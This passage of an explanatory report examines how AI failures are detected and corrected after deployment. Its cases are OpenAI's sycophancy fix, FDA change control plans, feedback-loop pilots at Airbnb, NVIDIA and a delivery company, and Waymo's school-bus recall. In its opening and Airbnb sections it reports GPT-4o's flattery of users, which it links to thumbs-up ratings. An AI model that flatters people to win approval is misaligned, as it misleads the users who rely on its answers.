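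The case is weaker evidence about how much damage the ratings did, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the new signal. Accounts also differ on how the memory feature affected sycophancy. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that memory made it stronger, whereas OpenAI said it had seen this in some cases but had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy.

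Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some releases early, and said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

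OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included results from sycophancy tests. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a tester's unease would now stop a launch. Internal testing can also still miss problems. In 2026, Anthropic found that its instruction to keep replies short lowered quality, even though the instruction had passed weeks of internal testing.

### Changes approved in advance

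OpenAI could set its own release criteria and then overrule its testers, but makers of medical devices in the United States have less freedom. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for significant changes. This process suits a scanner better than a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

The FDA lets a device's maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and changes that follow the plan then need no new submission. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the current guidance for AI devices dates from August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

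An earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out what a plan should contain. The maker lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data of the same type or supporting another make of scanner. For each change, it describes how it will collect data, retrain, test and update the device, with pass criteria fixed in advance. It also assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together, a combination that OpenAI's separate tests missed.

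The maker should test each new version against both the original device and the version before it. Otherwise, if each update was allowed to be two points worse than the last, five updates could lose ten points without any of them failing. If a version fails its criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records this and does not release the change.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

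The system works best for changes a maker can foresee. When an oversight unit finds an unexpected failure, the maker can use the plan only if the correction is one of the listed changes, such as ordinary retraining. A new use for the device, or a type of correction the plan does not list, must go through the FDA's usual process.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only the scan. Under its plan, the maker, Imvaria, combined the original model with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses the first version. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had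 the disease.

The new version found 37 of the 83 patients, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. It was right about six more patients overall, and the versions disagreed on ten, so the update fixed eight cases and broke two, a newly broken rate of 0.7%. The rate is probably low partly because the new version still contains the old one.

The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the difference between the versions. The test seems to compare how often each version diagnosed the disease, which was 63 times for both. The same test on correct answers, where the corrected version gained eight and lost two, gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the improvement could still be due to chance.

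But the plan required the new version only to meet the original targets and to rule out a loss of ten percentage points or more against the old version, not to improve on it. The new version met both requirements. A ten-point margin is generous for a device that finds fewer than half of the patients with the disease. People from Imvaria also co-wrote the paper. Using the same 300 patients again makes the comparison precise, but a company that tests many versions on them will eventually pick one that happens to suit those patients.

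### How many makers use plans

Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Public documents for only 72% of the plans described all four elements the researchers looked for. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. The two studies counted different sets of devices, which may account for some of the gap.

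Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and think device makers face barriers nobody has yet identified. Timing may partly explain the low figure, because the final guidance first appeared only in December 2024. Neither count shows whether devices with plans are safer or improve faster than those without.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. A significant change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment, unless the provider defined the change at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

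Generative AI is harder to fit into a plan, because a device maker that builds on another company's model may not know what will change or when. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a discussion paper published in August, the agency asked how makers should detect changes to a model they buy, and whether plans could cover some of them. Arnold & Porter also highlight the agency's broader question of whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper is not guidance, and the agency is taking comments until 19 October 2026.

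## What live deployments show about effectiveness

Few organisations have measured whether a loop like this reduces bad outcomes for customers. Naveed and colleagues' review includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report tests in live production.

An offline test can show that a detector finds faults in stored data, but not whether anyone acts on a flag or whether the correction lasts. Even a good live test of monitoring covers only detection. Little evidence has been published on the full loop of detection, handling and retraining, but that does not mean the loop fails. A company that runs one well has no particular reason to publish the results, and doing so would mean admitting how many cases went wrong.

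### Three companies' own results

Three recent papers trace how feedback from daily work led to changes in a system. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-support pilot at Airbnb. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) covers an assistant that answers staff questions at NVIDIA. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps auditors at a large Chinese delivery company rule on appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels.

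| | Airbnb | NVIDIA | Delivery company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Retrained models that find documents and draft replies | Smaller, retrained models for two steps of the assistant | Rules written by a person, in place of a language model |
| Compared with | The earlier models, and models retrained on labels made offline | The earlier, larger models | The earlier language model, and approving every appeal |
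| How long | Not stated, but "relatively short" | Three months of feedback | 22 days of rule changes |
| What they counted | Quality of document search and replies, and how often staff used the replies | Accuracy and speed of the two steps | Decisions that matched the auditors' |
| What they did not count | Customer satisfaction and time to resolve a case | Bad answers after the release | Verdicts from auditors who had not seen the system's answer |

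Only NVIDIA's assistant is a live system in the sense used here, because its answers go straight to the person who asked. At Airbnb and the delivery company, a person makes the final decision on every case, so feedback is much easier to collect than at the invented support service, where nobody looks at most cases.

### Airbnb's support pilot

When a customer writes to Airbnb, software looks up company documents and a language model drafts two replies. In the pilot, a human support agent marked which reply was better, whether she would use it and why. She also marked which documents were relevant and added any that were missing. People and a second language model checked these labels, and engineers used them to retrain the system.

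Forty agents each labelled about 11 cases a day, for a total of more than 5,000. At that rate, 5,000 cases would take a little over 11 working days if all 40 agents worked every day.

| Measure | Before | Retrained on offline labels | Retrained on labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents that appear in the top 75 results | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Top eight results that are relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
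| Helpfulness score (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

Incorrect replies fell by about a fifth, from 14.9% to 11.8%. But retraining on offline labels, which people made in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, produced between 50% and 70% of each gain in the table. Collecting labels during live work added the rest. The test cases came from the live labelling, which may favour the models trained on live labels.

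A filter may account for part of the remaining gain. A language model removed 14.3% of the new examples as unreliable before the document search was retrained. Without the filter, the search found 67.0% of the relevant documents, the same share as with offline labels.

The pilot's clearest advantage is speed. An update took three months with offline labels and weeks with live ones. A support service that changes its refund policy can't wait three months for an updated model.

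People comparing replies preferred the retrained model's 60% of the time and the old model's 33%. Agents also adopted the suggested replies 4.5% more often. Better replies could explain the increase, but so could agents growing used to accepting suggestions. Zhao and colleagues leave customer satisfaction and resolution time to future work, so we can't tell from the pilot whether customers were better off.

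In about 2,000 cases, the researchers compared labels that agents made during the conversation with labels they made afterwards. Timing mattered only for labels about missing documents, where the checkers agreed with 76.5% of the immediate labels and 63.9% of the later ones. An agent who has just searched for a policy without finding it can name it, but may not remember it an hour later. Agents can add the other labels after they have answered the customer.

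The other experiment compared two ways of choosing replies for training. Training the model on the replies agents preferred raised its helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered its citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. Training it only on preferred replies that agents had also chosen to use raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but improved citation accuracy to 0.137. People's preferences alone were a poor guide to accuracy, as with the thumbs-up ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery.

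The gains may also shrink as models improve. The same training data raised the helpfulness score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.37 to 0.64, but raised the score of a related 70-billion-parameter model only from 0.63 to 0.64.

### NVIDIA's staff assistant

NVIDIA's assistant serves more than 30,000 employees, about 800 of whom use it in a given week. One model, the router, sends each question to one of seven specialised tools, such as those for holidays or company policies. Another rewrites the question to improve the document search.

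In the first three months after release, employees gave 729 answers a thumbs-up and 495 a thumbs-down. They asked about 2,000 questions a week, so they rated roughly one answer in 20. Shukla and colleagues warn that so few ratings make a biased sample.

They traced 26 of the 495 bad answers to the router. In one case, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the tool for public holidays, which could not answer it. They attributed about 16 more to the rewriting step, an estimate from reading 250 of the cases. In one of these, the assistant took "RESS", short for Real Estate and Site Services, to mean "Resource Planning".

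The paper calls these the two dominant sources of failure, but together they account for only 8.5% of the bad answers. Even perfect corrections to both steps would have left the other 453, classed as "other errors", untouched. The team may still have been right to focus on these steps, since a wrong route is easier to recognise and correct than a vague answer.

Finding even these few failures took a lot of checking. A language-model judge marked 140 questions as wrongly routed, and experts agreed on only 32, a precision of 23%. (The paper gives 32 routing errors in its account of the training data and 26 in its count of failures.)

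The team then replaced the router, which had 70 billion parameters, with a retrained 8-billion-parameter model that was faster but no more accurate. Both routed 96% of test questions correctly. The small model needed retraining to reach that level, since without it the model routed only 14% correctly, or 86% with better instructions. The replacement cut routing time by 70%, from 0.26 seconds to 0.08, but an employee would hardly notice because the whole answer takes about 12 seconds.

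For the rewriting step, the team had only four suitable examples of failure. A large model wrote 5,000 artificial cases based on those four, and the team trained on most of them and tested on some of the rest. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%. This test measures how well the model handles variations on four known failures, which real employees' questions may not resemble.

Shukla and colleagues show that the assistant now answers the vacation and RESS questions correctly. They don't report how many thumbs-down ratings employees gave after the release, which would be the simplest check on whether the loop had helped them. A lower count would not have proved that it had, because employees who lose trust in an assistant also stop rating it.

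### Auditing appeals at a delivery company

At the delivery company, the system recommends approving or rejecting each appeal, and a human auditor decides. Over 22 days, a person wrote the system's rules and revised them based on the previous day's errors, without retraining any model. Engineers then turned the rules into program code, so the system now makes its recommendations without calling a language model.

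The method behind these revisions is to run the current rules on labelled cases and group the errors by cause (a missing rule, a wrong rule or two conflicting rules). Someone then writes one repair for each group and checks that it does not break cases the rules used to get right.

Zha and colleagues report that the finished rules were right in 79.6% of cases, compared with 72.7% for the language model they replaced. That comparison uses the cases on which the team developed the rules. The results on other cases are less impressive:

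| Test cases | Number | Approving every appeal | Rules after 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules | 993 | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| Held back | 1,462 | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| A recent week, which informed the last changes | 894 | 74.6% | 76.8% |

Accuracy on the cases the team held back rose from 77.0% to 77.3%, a gain of about four cases in 1,462. A program that approved every appeal would have scored 76.6%, which is within the margin of error.

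Accuracy understates how useful the rules are. Approving every appeal would catch none of the unjustified ones, while the rules caught 29% of those in the held-back set and missed the rest. About half of the rules' rejections (53%) were right. According to a comment in the code, the company would rather reject too often, because people can review a rejection but can't undo an approval.

The 3,349 cases that the paper attributes to a 22-day deployment are the sum of its three test sets, and 2,455 of them date from before the 22 days began. The auditors also saw the system's recommendation before they decided. If some of them simply agreed with it, the labels make the rules look more accurate than they are. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat to using such labels for evaluation.

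The results varied widely with the choice of test cases. On another 139 appeals, the coded rules were right 74.1% of the time, while the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 82.7% of the time without any rules. The same model without rules had scored only 43.8% on the development cases. The researchers attribute the rules' poor result to having tuned them to the normal mix of appeals, which these 139 did not match.

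The study offers better evidence for testing changes before release. An experienced employee replaced the 62 written rules with four and skipped the check for newly broken cases. Accuracy fell to about 67%, lower than with no rules.

Employees of the companies concerned wrote all three papers and had reasons to present the work favourably. NVIDIA also sells the tools its team used. A company would probably not have published a paper about a failed pilot. The papers show that feedback from daily work can improve a system's scores on stored cases, though sometimes only slightly. None reports how often a corrected failure happened again in live use.

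### Waymo's cars and school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis are a better test of whether a correction lasts, because people outside the company can count the failures using the cameras on Austin's school buses.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo's cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, when a car was stopping for a school bus, its software sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children could still be crossing.

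| Date | What happened | Violations counted by the Austin school district |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely | |
| 22 September | First known case of the fault | |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an urgent fix | |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars | |
| 20 November | The district writes to Waymo | 19 |
| 1 December | Another violation | 20 |
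| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars | |
| Mid-January 2026 | Violations on 12 and 14 January | 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into the remedy | |

Waymo had finished updating the cars three weeks before the recall, so the recall served only as a formal record of the fault and the remedy. The update is therefore the only software change to evaluate.

Some of the five violations often cited as proof that the update failed may have involved cars with the old software. According to the school district's letter, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, these five of the first 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its software. Waymo began updating its cars that same day and finished on 17 November.

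The later violations are harder to explain away. *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (Community Impact, 2025) reported one on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo told the district it had fixed the problem. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported the district's total of 24 violations in mid-January. *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (CBS News) reported at least four since the update.

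The early Austin figures fit both a partly successful update and one that had no effect on violations. The district counted 19 violations in roughly 13 weeks of school before the update was complete, and about five in the next five weeks of school, not counting Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to one a week, but there would still have been about a 30% chance of seeing so few violations afterwards if the update had made no difference.

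The violation counts may also mix several faults. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* says the district counted violations from the first week of classes in August, before most cars had the software release that Waymo blames. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta schools recorded nine violations between May 2025 and January 2026. Any violation from before the release must have had another cause.

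Waymo maintained that the update was enough. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA asked in an email of 24 November whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, saying it disagreed about the risk. Agreeing would have restricted the system for a few hours a day while the company found out whether the fix worked.

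Waymo kept investigating. In December, it met with the district to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). It also tested its software with the district's buses that month.

### A wrong answer from a remote agent

At least one of the later violations had a different cause from the one Waymo had corrected. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

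The car behaved correctly until it received the answer. Even if the November update worked exactly as Waymo intended, the car would still have passed the bus. The outcome for the children was the same as in September. A company will miss this case if it counts only recurrences of the old software fault. If it counts every passed bus instead, it will still need to read each case to know what to correct.

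More training for remote agents might help, but a car that has already stopped for a bus with flashing lights could also wait until the stop arm retracts. A wrong "No" would then do no harm, and a delay of a minute or so is minor compared with hitting a child.

Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, and five had human drivers. Waymo often compares its violations with those of human drivers, and has pointed to more than 10,000 a year by human drivers in Austin. These totals don't show who is safer, because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both groups. Waymo has said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country, but did not give a rate for Austin.

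### What the regulator found a year later

Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA found "a majority of incidents" in its earlier investigation came after Waymo completed the update. The regulator will also examine what caused the later incidents. Its query covers 2,895 Waymo cars.

This shows that Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the corrective update, more than a handful of times, but it does not show whether the update reduced the rate. The faulty release had been in wide use for only two months before the update was complete, and nearly a year has passed since then. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following ten, most would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three.

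The real incident totals are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the regulator's filing, notes that the filing hides them. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can calculate a rate without those totals and the number of buses the cars met.

Waymo said in The Straits Times that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is a sign of progress, because the company had linked 12 citations to the original fault in the seven weeks to 14 November 2025. But a citation depends on someone recording the violation and the police acting on it, and the first known case of the fault, on 22 September, did not lead to one.

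### From 1,000 failures to 132

A unit can do reasonable work at every step and still correct few of the cases it sets out to find, as the invented support service shows. Suppose the service uses the hypothetical judge, and its 19 reviewers read 2,000 of the 5,750 flagged cases in random order. Suppose also that engineers can trace 70% of the confirmed failures to a cause they can correct, and that 80% of those failures lead to a working correction.

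| Step | Share that gets through | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| The system handles a case poorly | | 1,000 |
| The judge flags it | 80% | 800 |
| A reviewer reads it | 35% | 278 |
| The reviewer recognises the failure | 85% | 237 |
| Engineers trace it to a correctable cause | 70% | 166 |
| The correction works | 80% | 132 |

Only about 13% of the day's failures end in a working correction, although four of the five steps succeed at least 70% of the time. The figures are rounded after the calculation.

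Most of the loss comes from the 522 flagged failures that nobody reads. If engineers made every correction work, the number of failures that end in a working correction would rise from 132 to 166. A judge that caught every failure, with as many false flags as before, would raise it to only 160, because most of the extra flagged failures would go unread. With the better ranking from the earlier example, reviewers would read 640 failures instead of 278, and about 305 would end in a working correction. The service should therefore improve its queue's ranking before it buys a better judge.

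### Why one correction can prevent many failures

The figure of 132 includes only the failures that led to a correction. Those corrections can prevent other failures too, because many failures share a cause that engineers need to find only once.

The missing refund orders, for example, account for 50 failures a day. Each failure has about a 24% chance of being flagged, read and recognised, so reviewers would confirm about 12 on the first day. Missing the other 38 hardly matters, because one correction that works stops all 50 daily failures and would prevent more than 18,000 over a year.

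The benefit depends on how many causes the failures have. Suppose all 1,000 daily failures came from 20 causes, with 50 failures each. Reviewers would almost certainly see every cause on the first day. Engineers could correct 14 of the causes, about 11 of the corrections would work, and the service would have roughly 560 fewer failures a day. If each of the 1,000 failures had its own cause and never happened again, the same reviewers and engineers would not prevent any failures.

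Real services fall somewhere in between, with a few common faults and many rare ones. NVIDIA's 453 "other errors" may be an example of rare faults adding up to most of the total, but nobody sorted them in enough detail to tell.

Rare causes also take much longer to find. With a 24% chance of confirming each failure, the unit would take about four weeks on average to confirm a failure from a cause that produces one a week, and more than four years if the cause produces one a year. If such a rare failure could kill someone, the unit can't rely on live cases to find it.

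These chances assume that the judge flags every type of failure equally well. A judge without payment records might never flag a missing refund, but a daily random audit of 1,000 unflagged cases would include one about every other day. The audit would be slower than finding 12 on the first day, but it would reveal the fault within about a week.

### Recurrence

A company that wants to know whether its unit works should first check whether corrected failures come back. The recurrence rate is

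failures of that type after the correction / cases after the correction in which it could have happened

At the invented service, the old version misses the refund order in 50 of 1,000 duplicate-charge cases a day, or 5%. If the corrected version misses it in five of 1,000, the rate falls to 0.5%, a 90% reduction.

The calculation has to include the number of cases. If fewer customers happened to be charged twice in January, missing refunds would fall even if engineers had done nothing. In Austin, this means counting all the stopped buses that Waymo's cars met, as well as the ones they passed.

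The unit should also count failures the same way before and after a fix. The rule that compares refund promises with refund orders works well because it checks every case. Flags from customers or reviewers are unsuitable, since people may stop looking for a failure once they hear that engineers have fixed it. At the delivery company, the system's accuracy once seemed to fall from 81.1% to 77.3%, but the drop disappeared when the team tested every version on the same cases.

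### Time to detection

Time to detection is the time from the first poorly handled case of a type until someone confirms the fault. The unit usually has to search old records after finding the fault to learn when the first case happened. Customers are exposed to the fault for the time to detection plus the time it takes to make and release the correction.

If the invented service takes ten days to detect the missing refunds and four more to correct them, 700 customers lose a refund. Detecting the fault in five days would spare 250 of them. Waymo took 56 days from the first known case to the last updated car, and 38 of those days passed before it decided to send out the fix. Its engineers were analysing a rise in such events during October, so diagnosis seems to have taken longer than the update.

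An average detection time can be misleading, because it leaves out faults that nobody has found. A unit that catches only obvious failures will have an excellent average. If it then finds a fault that has lasted a year, the average gets worse, even though finding the fault was useful.

### Harm per case

Harm per case is the total harm divided by the number of poorly handled cases. Unlike the failure rate, it falls when the unit repairs the damage. At the invented service, finding and repairing 80% of poorly handled cases instead of 60% cuts harm per case from 50 dollars to 35. With 1,000 such cases a day, that saves 15,000 dollars a day, even though the number of cases stays the same.

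The company should look at the total cost of failures as well as the average. If engineers eliminate 500 trivial failures a day that cost 10 dollars each, and 500 more serious ones remain, the total might fall from 50,000 dollars a day to 45,000 while the average rises from 50 dollars to 90. A manager who saw only the average would think the service had got worse.

Past harm is also a poor measure of risk when dangerous failures have so far ended well. None of the Waymo cars that passed a bus in Austin hit anyone, so the measured harm per case is close to zero. A company with failures like these has to estimate the risk from details of the near misses, such as how close the car came to a child and how fast it was going.

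### New failures caused

An estimate of a correction's benefit should subtract any new failures the correction causes. If the 11 successful corrections in the example with 20 causes together prevented 560 failures a day, but each correction caused ten new ones a day, the net reduction would be 450 a day.

New failures can take time to appear. While developing its rules, the delivery company's team added one that rejected an appeal if the screen showed a code for shared liability. Two rounds later, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. The screen showed the current code, which an auditor might have changed only minutes earlier while granting the appeal. The team corrected the rule, and accuracy returned to 90% in the next round. Each round had only 10 to 20 cases, so the fall amounts to a few decisions, but it exposed a misunderstanding that no document would have revealed.

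The account should include every change to the system, whatever its purpose. Waymo's school-bus fault began with a routine release, so counting only the failures that corrections caused would leave out the release that did the most damage.

The invented service could test whether a correction caused an improvement by keeping a random 5% of duplicate-charge cases on the old version for ten days. About 25 of those 500 cases would go wrong, and the rule would find each one so that staff could pay the refund the same day. The other 9,500 cases would go to the new version over the same period, with the same customers and policy. If about 48 of them went wrong, the error rate would be 0.5%, compared with 5% on the old version, and no change in the customers could explain the difference. Waymo could not reasonably leave faulty software on some of its cars near schools, so it has to compare periods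 instead and publish how many stopped buses its cars met in each.
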